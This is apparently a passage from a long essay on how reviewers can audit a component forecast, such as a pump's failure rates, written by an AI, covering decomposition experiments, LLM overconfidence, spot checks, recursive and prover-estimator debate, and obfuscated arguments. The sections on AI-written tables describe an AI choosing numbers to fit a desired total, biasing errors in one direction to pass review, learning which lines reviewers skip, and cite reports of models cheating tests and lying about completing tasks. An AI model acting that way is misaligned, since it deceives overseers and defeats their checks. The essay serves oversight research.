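The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg make a more general objection in *Holism, Entrenchment, and the Future of Climate Model Pluralism* (2010). Although a climate model has separate modules for such things as the atmosphere, the oceans and sea ice, these exchange results continually while the model runs, so the behaviour of each depends on the others. Modellers also adjust modules to make the whole model work. A cloud module may contain a setting that compensates for an error somewhere else, and later modules may then be built around that setting. Lenhard and Winsberg argue that scientists can't determine which module is responsible when the model succeeds or fails, a view called *holism*.

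One reply is that the second half of the argument depends on how people set the modules' values. Oliver and colleagues recommend calibrating each embedded model with experiments that involve few or no others. Modelers who set a value this way can't have chosen it to hide an error elsewhere. This helps only partly with climate, because researchers can measure some processes separately but can't reproduce a whole ocean and atmosphere in a laboratory. Separate calibration also doesn't prevent the modules from interacting when the model runs.

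Another reply is that a model can be good enough for a purpose even if nobody can credit its success to particular modules. The National Research Council points out that insisting on proof of a climate model's accuracy could mean doing nothing when action is needed. This is a good defence of using climate models, but it concedes that they can't be audited module by module. It also relies on tests of the whole model, and few observations directly test a forecast for the next hundred years. Scientists often compare several models instead. The council notes that the uncertainty calculated by the usual statistical methods then shrinks as models are added, even though all the models share the same gaps in climate physics.

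Holism is therefore a strong objection where parts interact constantly and modellers have tuned them together. It is a weak objection to a prediction about a pump when the parts' failure rates came from separate tests. But if the AI chose the numbers in its table to match a total it already had, the board's 0.03, like the setting in the cloud module, may help produce the right total but is not evidence about boards.

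### A test for each condition

The table lists the conditions that must hold for tests of the pump's parts to support a forecast for the whole pump, with a test relevant to each.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Each part stays within the conditions in which someone tested it | Measure temperature, grit and vibration at the seal inside a working pump, and compare them with the seal tests |
| The tests examined everything that the forecast depends on | Vary each input in the model, and check that at least one real test responds to the same input |
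| No important process is missing | Run complete pumps in houses and look for failures that no part test produced |
| The parts affect one another as the model assumes | Predict the result of a test on the motor, bearing and seal together, then run it |
| The combination rule still holds in the new setting | Remove or disable one part at a time and see whether the pump stops when the model says it should |
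| Known errors will not grow in the new setting | Explain the error, predict how it should change at an intermediate condition, and test there |
| A correct total does not come from cancelling errors | Record which part failed, and repeat the test with heavier use |
| Nobody adjusted the parts to fit the total | Trace each rate to its data, and re-estimate it without any data on whole pumps |

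## Whether people and language models judge parts better than wholes

The fifth premise of a component audit is that the reviewer can judge components reliably. Even with evidence from hardware tests, someone has to decide whether 0.02 a year is a believable rate for the pump's seal. An audit is of little use unless the reviewer can judge the components more reliably than they could judge the 55% directly.

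Producing a good estimate from parts is a different skill from detecting a bad estimate by checking its parts. The experiments people often use to defend this premise, in which splitting a problem into parts leads to a better estimate, test the first skill. Suppose the AI's three rates are correct, and an engineer who hasn't seen them estimates 0.04 for the seal, 0.01 for the bearing and 0.01 for the control board. The engineer's errors cancel, so the total of 0.06 is exactly right, but as an auditor the same engineer would object to two correct lines of the AI's table. Conversely, a repair technician might have no idea how long whole pumps last but enough experience of leaking seals to see at once that 0.002 is too low.

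Most experiments measure only how well people produce estimates.

### Estimating by parts

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students at the Wharton School to estimate quantities such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half the students answered directly. The others answered simpler questions, such as how many people smoked and how many cigarettes each smoker used in a day, and the researchers combined the answers. They scored each estimate by its error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. A perfect estimate has a ratio of 1. If the true value is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 both have a ratio of 5.

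Three groups of students provided 13 comparisons between direct estimates and estimates by parts. Estimates by parts were significantly better in nine and slightly worse in one. The gain was largest where students knew least. For the number of families in the country, the median ratio was about 1.3 with either method. For the number of postcards that Philadelphia high-school students had sent to a radio contest, the median ratio fell from 831 to 148 in one group and from 351 to 185 in another when students estimated by parts. Estimating by parts also prevented many wild guesses. For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the estimates by parts.

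The researchers had written the simpler questions themselves. In a small side test, 11 students who had to break the problems down on their own did worse than 11 who received a ready-made breakdown, although the difference could be due to chance.

Nearly two decades later, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, concluded that the method had more limited value than people had thought. They expected estimation by parts to help only when the total was both very large and very uncertain, and they collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities from 280 people. The table gives the average error ratios. All quantities except wheat are for the United States.

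| Quantity | Estimated directly | Estimated by parts |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Land area in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
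| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |

The last six quantities are very large, with true values above three million. Estimating by parts improved the estimates for five of them, though only the gains for land area, accidents and wheat were statistically significant. MacGregor and Armstrong report a median reduction of 19.78 for these six and call it roughly a 20-fold improvement, but they got this number by subtracting one ratio from the other. For wheat, subtraction gives a reduction of 38.8, although the error became only 6.6 times smaller. Dividing the ratios instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

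Estimating by parts gave worse estimates for three of the four smaller quantities, and much worse ones for Argentine immigration. This shows that the method can harm estimates of ordinary quantities, but four problems are too few to show that it usually does.

MacGregor and Armstrong explain the pattern with three conditions: the total must be hard to estimate, people must make smaller proportional errors on the parts than on the total, and the errors in the parts must not be strongly positively correlated, or they would compound instead of cancelling. Wheat met all three conditions. For Argentine immigration, people disagreed about each part as much as they did about the total, and the errors in the parts were not independent. The middle half of the estimates covered a factor of 10 when people estimated the total directly and about 140 when they estimated it by parts. The researchers had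 assumed people would know one of the parts, the US population, but the median error on it was almost a factor of two.

Even where splitting the problem prevented wild guesses, it didn't make estimates precise. Across all ten quantities, 10.9% of direct estimates and 9.0% of estimates by parts were within 10% of the truth. People had expected 39% of their direct estimates and 33% of their estimates by parts to be that close.

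The pump's 55% differs from the numbers that benefited from being broken into parts. It has to lie between 0% and 100%, and someone who has sold similar pumps for decades may be able to estimate it well without knowing anything about seals. These experiments therefore give little reason to think that a person who estimates three failure rates from memory would do better than one who estimates survival directly. A reactor risk of one in a million seems better suited to being broken into parts, because nobody has a feel for such small numbers, but MacGregor and Armstrong didn't test very small probabilities.

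An auditor can look up values, which is a large advantage over the people in these experiments, who worked from memory. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that a forecaster with a practical problem could look up the US population. No one can look up the ten-year survival of a new pump, but there may be records for its seal.

The postcard contest also accidentally tested whether people notice a wrong number. The 1975 article reported 66.5 billion postcards instead of 66.5 million. Its authors missed the mistake in proofreading, and MacGregor and Armstrong write that other papers repeated the number without anyone questioning it. Splitting the number into parts would have quickly exposed the mistake, but apparently no reader thought to do it. If Philadelphia had 300,000 high-school students and all of them took part, each would have written more than 220,000 postcards by hand.

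### Groups that correct one another

People who work on an estimate together can question each other's components. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this in Argentina, with 900 people and more than 1,000 recorded deliberations. Participants first worked alone on eight questions, such as how many steps there are inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk. They then discussed four of them in a text chatroom, for five minutes each, and finally answered all eight alone again.

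In the first experiment, 125 groups of four could reach agreement however they liked. Ten raters scored each conversation on how much the group split the problem into parts and how much it combined its members' initial guesses. Groups that relied more on parts had smaller errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.20).

Better groups might prefer to work by parts, so the researchers next randomly assigned half of 60 groups to split the problem and estimate the pieces, and the other half to share their first guesses and combine them. Splitting the problem reduced the error by 0.26 standard deviations, a small effect that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The agreed answers in the groups that split the problem beat 73% of the members' initial guesses, compared with 63% in the groups that combined guesses.

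In the last experiment, all 160 participants had to split the problems, 80 of them in groups of four and 80 alone. Errors fell in both conditions, but by 0.58 standard deviations more in the groups. Some of this advantage may come from hearing three other people's numbers. The experiment can't separate that from any benefit of splitting problems together, because no groups discussed the questions without splitting them.

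Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues suspected that group members were catching each other's mistakes, so they counted phrases people use to correct a quantity, such as "too much" and "better". Groups used these phrases much more often than individuals did, and their use was weakly correlated with lower error afterwards (−0.18). This is the part of the study closest to an audit, but the evidence is weak because the analysis was exploratory and the same phrases did not predict accuracy in the first experiment.

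One of the published conversations also shows how a sensible correction can make an estimate worse. A group member compared the Obelisk to a building with 20 floors and 10 steps per floor, which makes 200 steps. Another objected that a floor has more like 15 steps, which makes 300, and the group settled on 250. The true number is 206. If the objection was right, 20 floors must have been too many, and the two errors in the first estimate had nearly cancelled. An auditor who corrects one line of the pump's table and leaves the others unchecked can make the total worse in the same way.

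### One judge for each step

The experiment most like a component audit used Roger Ebert's film reviews. In Ought (2020), William Saunders and four colleagues asked whether people can evaluate an argument when each person sees only a small piece of it.

An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that they could call true or false with at least 90% confidence. The expert then built the best case for the claim, whether or not it was true, by supporting it with several subclaims and each subclaim with short quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against each step.

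The judges had not read the review, and each judged a single step. Some saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others were told to assume that all the subclaims were true and estimate how likely the main claim was to be true. In a pump audit, the equivalent would be to ask one reviewer whether the test data support a rate of 0.02 for the seal, and another whether the three rates support 55%. An argument passed only if every step passed.

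The team analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with about four steps each. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence could do no better than guess. With the most favourable scoring, checking the steps rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. This scoring required almost the lowest of the judges' estimates for each step to be above 23%, a rule the team picked after seeing the results. Under another reasonable rule, which required three-quarters of the judges to put a step above 50%, nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. The verdicts were then correct for 28 of the 49 arguments, barely better than chance.

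The verdict depended so much on the scoring because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps. They also tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false.

Ought found that the judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed, much as the mechanics overlooked missing branches of a fault tree. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's *political* statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but not that the politics excited the reviewer, who in fact cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could not show that this evidence was missing, because the expert could only quote from the review.

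Other steps misled judges because the necessary context was elsewhere. Quotations that mentioned "kids" and "brats" seemed to support a claim that a film was about high-school activists, although the rest of the review suggested that the characters were adults. A pump reviewer who sees only the seal's warranty returns could make the same mistake. The returns may support 0.02, while a sales report given to another reviewer shows that nearly all those pumps went to towns with clean water.

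The rule that every step must pass adds a problem of its own. Suppose judges wrongly reject 10% of sound steps and wrongly accept 20% of flawed ones, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that an argument with n steps passes is then

no flawed step: 0.9ⁿ

one flawed step: 0.2 · 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

With four steps, 66% of sound arguments and 15% of flawed ones pass. With 20 steps, 12% of sound arguments and 3% of flawed ones pass. A sound argument is 4.5 times as likely to pass as a flawed one at either length, so a pass remains good evidence that the argument is sound. But at 20 steps, a rejection is almost no evidence that the argument is flawed, because 88% of sound arguments are rejected too.

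An audit of numbers can avoid much of this, because a reviewer who doubts a line can change it and recalculate the total. If the seal's rate is 0.025 instead of 0.02, ten-year survival is 52% and the manufacturer can still afford the warranty, so it would be a mistake to reject the whole table over that line.

The experiment has other limits, most of which Ought lists itself. Ought's staff, who knew the aims, wrote both the claims and the arguments, and some judges saw several steps of the same argument. The experiment also did not show that more steps are better. In a shorter version, the judge saw the main claim with quotations directly below it, so one person could read the whole argument. With scoring again chosen afterwards, this version was right 65% of the time and the longer one 69%, a difference too small to be informative with so few arguments.

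### Language models and their ranges

A reviewer could also ask a language model whether 0.02 is right for the seal. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested models on quantities that resemble component estimates. They calculated 178 averages from large public datasets on jobs, company finance and health. Most were for narrow groups that nobody is likely to have written about, such as the average weight of adults with diabetes who have a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models had to give a probability distribution for each average.

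On average, most of the six models were no more accurate than an estimate from five randomly chosen records, and their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. Still, combining the distributions from one of the models, o4-mini, with 30 records gave better estimates than the same records alone for 71% of the job statistics and 82% of the company statistics, but only 50% of the health statistics. These models are well behind today's best, so the exact figures may be out of date. The results suggest that an auditor should use a model's estimate for the seal to supplement warranty records, not to replace them.

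A range for each component would be more useful than a single number, but ranges guarantee limits for the total only if each contains the true value. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for ranges on 500 Fermi questions from a school science competition. The ranges that the models gave with 99% confidence contained the answer only about 65% of the time. If ranges for the pump's three rates were equally unreliable and their errors were independent, all three would contain the true value only about 27% of the time.

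Asking the OpenAI model for 99% ranges instead of 90% ranges raised the share that contained the answer only from 63% to 64%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had access to only a portion of the possibilities consistent with its information, and so leaves out the extremes.

The researchers corrected the ranges with a method called *conformal prediction*. On separate questions with known answers, they measured how far each answer fell outside the model's range. They then widened every new range by enough to have covered 99% of the known answers, and the widened ranges contained close to 99% of the new answers. An auditor could do the same by first asking the AI for failure rates of parts in older pumps. The correction is reliable only if the new parts resemble the old ones. Even then, it holds on average over many parts and doesn't guarantee the range for any particular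 seal.

### When splitting the question hurts a model

Fortuna and Bertalanič, whose small models shared many errors on Fermi questions, also had the models estimate by parts. The models listed the factors and a program multiplied them, which ruled out arithmetic mistakes. The average error grew by 0.54 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3.5, and the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 52% to 67%. Adding a list of reference values made the estimates even worse.

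Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that relieving a model of the arithmetic doesn't help if it chooses the wrong factors, and that multiplying several wrong factors can give a far worse answer than one wrong guess. This happened to the people who estimated Argentine immigration. Giving each model a template for breaking the problem down, but letting it calculate the answer itself, reduced the error by about 5%, though this could be chance. The ordinary prompt already asked for explicit reasoning, so neither test compared estimating by parts with a pure guess. The models also ran without extended reasoning, and the results might not apply to stronger models.

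In a forecasting experiment by the company FutureSearch, stronger models did slightly better when questions were broken into parts (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*). The researchers chose 500 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether a certain drug would win approval by the end of the year. An AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions for each question, and GPT-5 researched the sub-questions and gave each a probability. Gemini 3 Pro then made the final forecast, with or without this material.

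They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The sub-questions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. The paper's summary calls this a significant improvement, but when the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from their 500 questions, the forecasts with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of the samples. That is just short of the usual 95% standard, even for a one-sided test.

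The gain came entirely from better calibration, meaning that events given, say, a 30% chance happened closer to 30% of the time. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't.

It is also unclear whether splitting the question caused the improvement. The sub-questions brought in more research, most of it from two days after the original research, and no comparison group received as much research without sub-questions. The experiment is even weaker evidence about component models, because no formula combined the answers. Gemini 3 Pro read them and chose a number, so a reviewer who corrected one sub-forecast could not calculate the new total.

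### How large an error a reviewer can find

None of these experiments measured how many planted errors reviewers found in a numerical component model. The pump's manufacturer could run such a test with older pumps, whose failure records are complete. It would prepare correct tables for 40 of them and change one rate in half of the tables. Some reviewers would see the whole table and others only the predicted survival, but both groups would have the same records and the same time. The manufacturer would count both missed errors and false alarms, because a reviewer who objects to everything finds every error. The test would measure only how well reviewers find errors like the planted ones, so some tables should also have a missing part or a wrong combination rule.

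Even an excellent reviewer can find only errors that are detectable from the records. Suppose the AI gives the seal a failure rate of 0.02 per year and the true rate is 0.10. Records of 100 seals over one year would include about ten failures instead of the expected two. A reviewer who objects whenever there are five or more failures would catch the error more than 95% of the time, and would wrongly object to a correct rate about 5% of the time. If the true rate is 0.03, a reviewer needs records of roughly 2,000 seals to do almost as well.

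The error that is harder to find also has less effect on the prediction. A seal rate of 0.10 would reduce the pump's ten-year survival from 55% to 25%, whereas 0.03 would reduce it only to 50%. But small errors can add up if they are in the same direction. If all three true rates are 50% higher than the AI's estimates, a reviewer with 100 records for each part would probably accept every estimate, yet only 41% of the pumps would last ten years.

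## Auditing a component model that an AI wrote

If the AI's three failure rates for the pump are each a third too low, they can all pass review, and the forecast will be that 55% of pumps last ten years when only 41% will. An honest estimator would rarely make errors that large in the same direction on all three rates, unless the errors shared a cause. An author who wanted approval could set the rates too low deliberately, and training that rewards approval could produce the same low rates without anyone intending it.

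The sixth premise of a component audit is that the model shown is the source of the number, and that its author did not shape it to mislead. Both parts need testing, because a table can be the source of a forecast and still have errors that favour one answer.

### Whether the table produced the number

The auditor can start by recalculating the total. The pump's rates do give 55%, but they would also give 55% if the AI had chosen them to match a figure for similar appliances.

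Changing an input is more informative, provided the AI can't simply redo the sum. Any competent system told to replace the control board's 0.03 with 0.01 will calculate 67%. A better test is to start a new conversation, describe the same pump with a board that has failed at a rate of 0.01 a year in earlier products, and ask only for ten-year survival. If the forecast is 56%, the board's failure rate evidently has little influence on the AI's forecasts.

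The auditor can also ask the original question many times in separate conversations. Suppose the rate for each part typically varies by about 50% from one table to the next. If the AI estimates the parts independently, the total rate should vary by about 30%, and survival should mostly fall between 46% and 66%. If survival is instead between 54% and 56% in every table, the AI probably chose the total first.

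Asking the AI how it reached its answer is less reliable. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) distinguishes explanations that sound plausible from those that describe how the answer was actually produced. It cites Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that a model's written reasoning can omit factors that biased its answer, and Jin and colleagues (2025), whose work suggests that explanations optimised for plausibility may mislead users. Suppose the manufacturer's question mentioned that a rival advertises 60% survival. That figure could raise the AI's answer without appearing in the table. The auditor can test for this by deleting the sentence and asking again.

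Recent systems also sometimes misreport their own work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. These rates are weak evidence of how AIs behave on ordinary tasks, but estimating the seal's failure rate may also be impossible if nobody has recorded how that seal fails. An auditor should therefore tell the AI that "no data" is an acceptable entry, and be suspicious of a long table that never uses it.

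A table can support a number even if it wasn't used to produce it. A mathematician may guess a theorem years before finding a proof, and readers can judge the proof without knowing where the guess came from. Zhang and colleagues call this *verifiability without transparency*, meaning that a person decides whether to accept a claim by checking its content, without access to the AI's internal state. The pump's table can likewise support its number if outside evidence confirms the table.

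However, the auditor can't count the match between the table and the stated total as evidence. The auditor also learns less about the AI's other forecasts from checking the table. Confirming the seal's failure rate supports every forecast for a pump with that seal if the AI really calculates from part failure rates, but not if it works from appliance averages. The simplest precaution is to ignore the AI's stated total and use the total from the corrected table.

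### Small errors in one direction

Suppose an AI estimates the yearly cost of warranty repairs by multiplying ten factors, each of which is 20% too high. If the evidence on each factor is too imprecise to reveal a 20% error, a reviewer will accept all ten. The estimate is then 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times the true cost.

Independent errors of the same typical size would usually distort the product much less, typically by a factor of 1.8 under the square-root rule. If the errors followed a bell curve on the log scale, the estimate would be too high by a factor of 6.2 or more in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. An author who chooses the direction of each error can produce an overestimate that large every time.

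The best defence is to calculate the total from the reviewer's own ranges, because the result then doesn't depend on where the AI placed its figures within those ranges. But with ten factors, the resulting range can be very wide. If each true factor is between 0.8 and 1.2 times its estimate, the true product is between 0.11 and 6.2 times the estimated one.

When the ranges are too wide to settle the decision, the reviewer can compare the AI's figures with separate best estimates and check whether they all differ in the same direction. Suppose the AI's figure is higher for all ten factors. If each figure were equally likely to be above or below the estimate, independently of the others, this would happen once in 1,024 cases. The reviewer can therefore no longer treat the errors as independent, but the pattern does not prove that anyone meant to mislead, because an AI that took all ten figures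 from one pessimistic handbook would produce it too.

Training can make errors harder to catch even if the AI has no plan to deceive. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that training on human feedback rewards work for appearing correct to human judges, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones the judges miss. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI makes 20 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones in every 100 tables, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Training then removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

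| Errors per 100 tables | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 20 | 2 |
| Subtle | 20 | 18 |
| Caught by reviewers | 20 | 3.6 |
| Missed by reviewers | 20 | 16.4 |

The AI has improved, but by much less than it seems. The number of errors that reviewers catch falls by 82%, but the number they miss falls by only 18%. If the manufacturer relied on a measurement from before training, when reviewers caught half of all errors, it would expect them to miss about as many errors as they now catch, or 3.6. They actually miss 16.4. Planted errors used to test reviewers therefore need to be of the kind that the current AI makes, and the manufacturer has to repeat the test whenever the AI changes.

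The paper also predicts that AI systems will make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. In its example, an AI writes a test for whether another AI is scheming and puts the word "scheming" in the file name, which could warn the AI under test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. Similarly, a reviewer of pump tables may be used to finding misplaced decimal points but never think to check whether a cited test report exists. The paper's argument is conceptual, and it does not measure how far training has shifted AI errors away from human ones.

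### How much a spot check can find

A long model may have too many components for an auditor to check them all. Suppose it has 100 and the auditor checks ten at random, without making any mistakes. If one component is wrong, the auditor has a 10% chance of finding it. If ten are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is 67%. To raise the chance to 95%, the auditor would have to check 95 components if one is wrong, but only 25 if ten are.

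Whether a 10% chance is good enough depends on how much one error can change the prediction. Suppose a more detailed model of the pump has 100 parts, each with a failure rate of 0.0006 a year, so the total is still 0.06. Doubling one of the rates raises the total by 1%, which hardly matters. But if the AI has written 0.0006 for a part whose true rate is 0.04, only 37% of pumps will last ten years, and the spot check has a 90% chance of missing the error.

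Checking the lines that could change the total most is usually a better use of time than checking lines at random. But if the rule for choosing lines is predictable, an AI trained on the reviewers' verdicts can learn which lines they never check. The auditor should therefore also check some lines at random, and choose them only after the AI has submitted its final table.

Even random checks are poor at catching small errors that all go in the same direction. If all 100 rates are 20% too low, every line checked is wrong, but no single error is large enough to notice. Random checks also can't select a component that is missing from the list.

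### Flaws that nobody can locate

The auditor could ask a second AI to find the wrong line instead of drawing lines at random. In *recursive debate*, one AI defends the table and the other attacks the line it considers weakest, such as the control board's 0.03. The first AI supports that line with several more specific claims, and its opponent attacks one of those. They continue until they reach a claim that the auditor can settle, such as the highest temperature that a capacitor's data sheet allows, and the auditor judges only that claim.

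*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains how much work debate could save, and why the saving can disappear. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and justifying each one takes another 1,000. The full argument then has about a million steps, but a debate that follows a single disputed step needs only 2,000. This works only if the opponent disputes a step that is actually wrong. If one step is wrong and neither AI knows which, the opponent has to check them all, which brings the total back to a million.

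The standard example uses prime numbers. A computer can quickly test whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime. But if the number is the product of two large primes, no known method can find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Suppose an AI falsely claims that such a number is prime. The AI divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent can run the test and prove that at least one of these ten claims is false, but can't say which. When the opponent picks a range, the first AI divides it into ten smaller ones. For a small number like 8,051, the opponent could find the factors, 83 and 97. For a number with hundreds of digits, the debate will almost certainly end in a range that contains no factor, and the judge will side with the AI that lied.

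A judge might still become suspicious of this obfuscated argument because it relies on a search nobody could carry out. Other obfuscated arguments have no such warning sign. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* reports that obfuscation also arose naturally in earlier experiments, where people debated physics problems in front of human judges. A debater defending a wrong answer could often break it into claims that all looked reasonable. The honest debater knew the answer was wrong but could only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument, so the two cases look much the same to the judge.

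The researchers who ran these debates believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had studied. They had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts, who might have found the errors. They concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if following random branches would expose a flaw, either because the argument is short enough or because it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. For the same reason, ten random checks are much more likely to find a wrong component when ten components are wrong than when only one is.

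A flaw is unlikely to go unnoticed this way in the pump's three-line table, but it could in a reactor model with thousands of events. A reviewer may have good evidence that such a model's total is wrong, perhaps because similar plants have failed more often than the model predicts, and still find nothing wrong with any single line. The reviewer should not drop the objection just because nobody can identify the faulty line.

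### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation* proposes a form of debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. The critic only states how doubtful each claim is, and the author of the argument has to show that these doubts are mistaken. The author is called the *prover* and the critic the *estimator*. A debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether at least 40% of the pumps will last ten years. The estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The more this probability favours the prover's answer, the more the prover earns on average, though the amount is small.
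2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, then splits the question into a few subclaims that together determine the answer.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A program uses these probabilities to draw "true" or "false" at random for each subclaim, then works out the answer that the draws imply. If this answer differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction that the prover named, the prover gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses the difference. The estimator gains whatever the prover loses, and vice versa.
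5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a human judge's verdict replaces the random draw.

Suppose the prover makes a false claim and splits it into four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, but neither AI can identify which. The estimator assigns each subclaim a 75% probability of being true, on the basis that exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be it. This agrees with its earlier estimate that the main claim is false, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison. If the prover picks a subclaim for the human to judge and calls 75% too low, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, which averages out to zero. Calling 75% too high also averages zero. To gain on average, the prover would need better information than the estimator about where the flaw is. In ordinary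 recursive debate, the critic loses when nobody can find the flaw, but here the prover gains nothing when that happens.

An honest prover can win because the game eventually exposes a mistaken doubt. Suppose the main claim is true but the estimator gives it only a 30% probability. If the estimator then gives high probabilities to all the subclaims, it contradicts that estimate, and the prover gains the difference. If it doubts one of the subclaims, the prover picks that one and continues. In the end, the estimator either contradicts itself or doubts something that the human judge confirms. Because the stakes rise each round, the prover's final gain outweighs its earlier losses.

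The paper proves that for any prover there is an estimator that can compete with it in this way, using a comparable amount of computation. But the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about 4,000 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to split each claim into only a few subclaims.

An honest prover can count on winning only if the argument is *stable*. Suppose the probability that any given subclaim gets the wrong answer is at most ε. A split is ρ-stable if, however these errors depend on one another,

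P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ · ε

A smaller ρ means a more robust argument. The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. Suppose 80 of 120 do. At least 20 of those 80 would have to be wrong for the claim to be false, so ρ is 80/20, or 4. If each favourable study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong.

The stability of the argument for the pump depends on how much error the decision can tolerate. Suppose that any of the three rates that is wrong is 0.02 too low. With one wrong rate, 45% of pumps still last ten years, and with two, 37% do. The warranty needs 40% of pumps to last that long, so it takes two errors to overturn the conclusion, and ρ is 3/2. If the warranty needed 50%, one error would be enough, and ρ would be 3.

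The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The earlier definition of stability used conditional probabilities, meaning how likely one subclaim is to be wrong given the answers to others. The corrected definition uses the unconditional probability that each subclaim is wrong, and allows the errors to be related in any way. The last three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the mistake.

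The stability condition means that the protocol rejects some correct arguments. Take a valid proof with 100 steps, in which a mistake at any step would ruin the conclusion, so that ρ is 100. The estimator can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be wrong. The prover can show that any step it chooses is right, but it gains only 0.01 because the estimator already gave that step a 99% chance of being right. The estimator can therefore reject the whole proof with very little penalty. The protocol can't avoid this, because a false proof with one hidden error would look the same. The paper suggests that future protocols could have a computer verify mathematical claims and reserve debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. For the pump, a spreadsheet can check the addition, so only the evidence for the rates would need a debate.

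This is a theoretical result about training. It shows that correct answers receive more reward on average over many questions, so a system trained with such debates should learn to give them. It does not guarantee that any particular table is correct. It also assumes that the honest prover knows the answer to every subclaim and that the human verdict in the last round is correct. The paper leaves experiments with language models to future work.

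### Many small checks or one large one

A manufacturer deciding on one warranty needs a guarantee about one table. Zhang and colleagues analyse this situation, in which a person questions a single AI about a fixed claim. The person sets in advance δ, the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, and γ, the highest acceptable chance of rejecting a true one.

The main example is a conference schedule that an AI claims has no conflicts. Before asking the AI any questions, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organiser then draws one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If any check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule. Each passed check adds evidence, and the organiser accepts the schedule once there is enough to satisfy δ. The organiser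 can make only a limited number of checks, and rejects the schedule if they run out before there is enough evidence.

The chance that a false claim passes one check is at most

1 − c(1 − q)

where q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c is the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. With 100 requirements, of which at least one fails, q is 0.99. If c is 0.9 and δ is 5%, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks, far more than most people would make. It would be quicker to go through the whole list twice. That takes 200 checks and leaves at most a 1% chance of missing a conflict.

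More checks make a false claim less likely to pass but, as with the film-review arguments, also give a true claim more chances to fail. The AI may cite the wrong record, or the person may misread a correct one. In one of the paper's numerical examples, δ is 10%, γ is 20%, and a correct check passes a false claim at most 20% of the time. The reviewer's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls slightly with each check. A false claim could pass 21% of the time with one check, and a true claim could fail 22% of the time with twelve, but any number of checks from 2 to 11 meets both limits.

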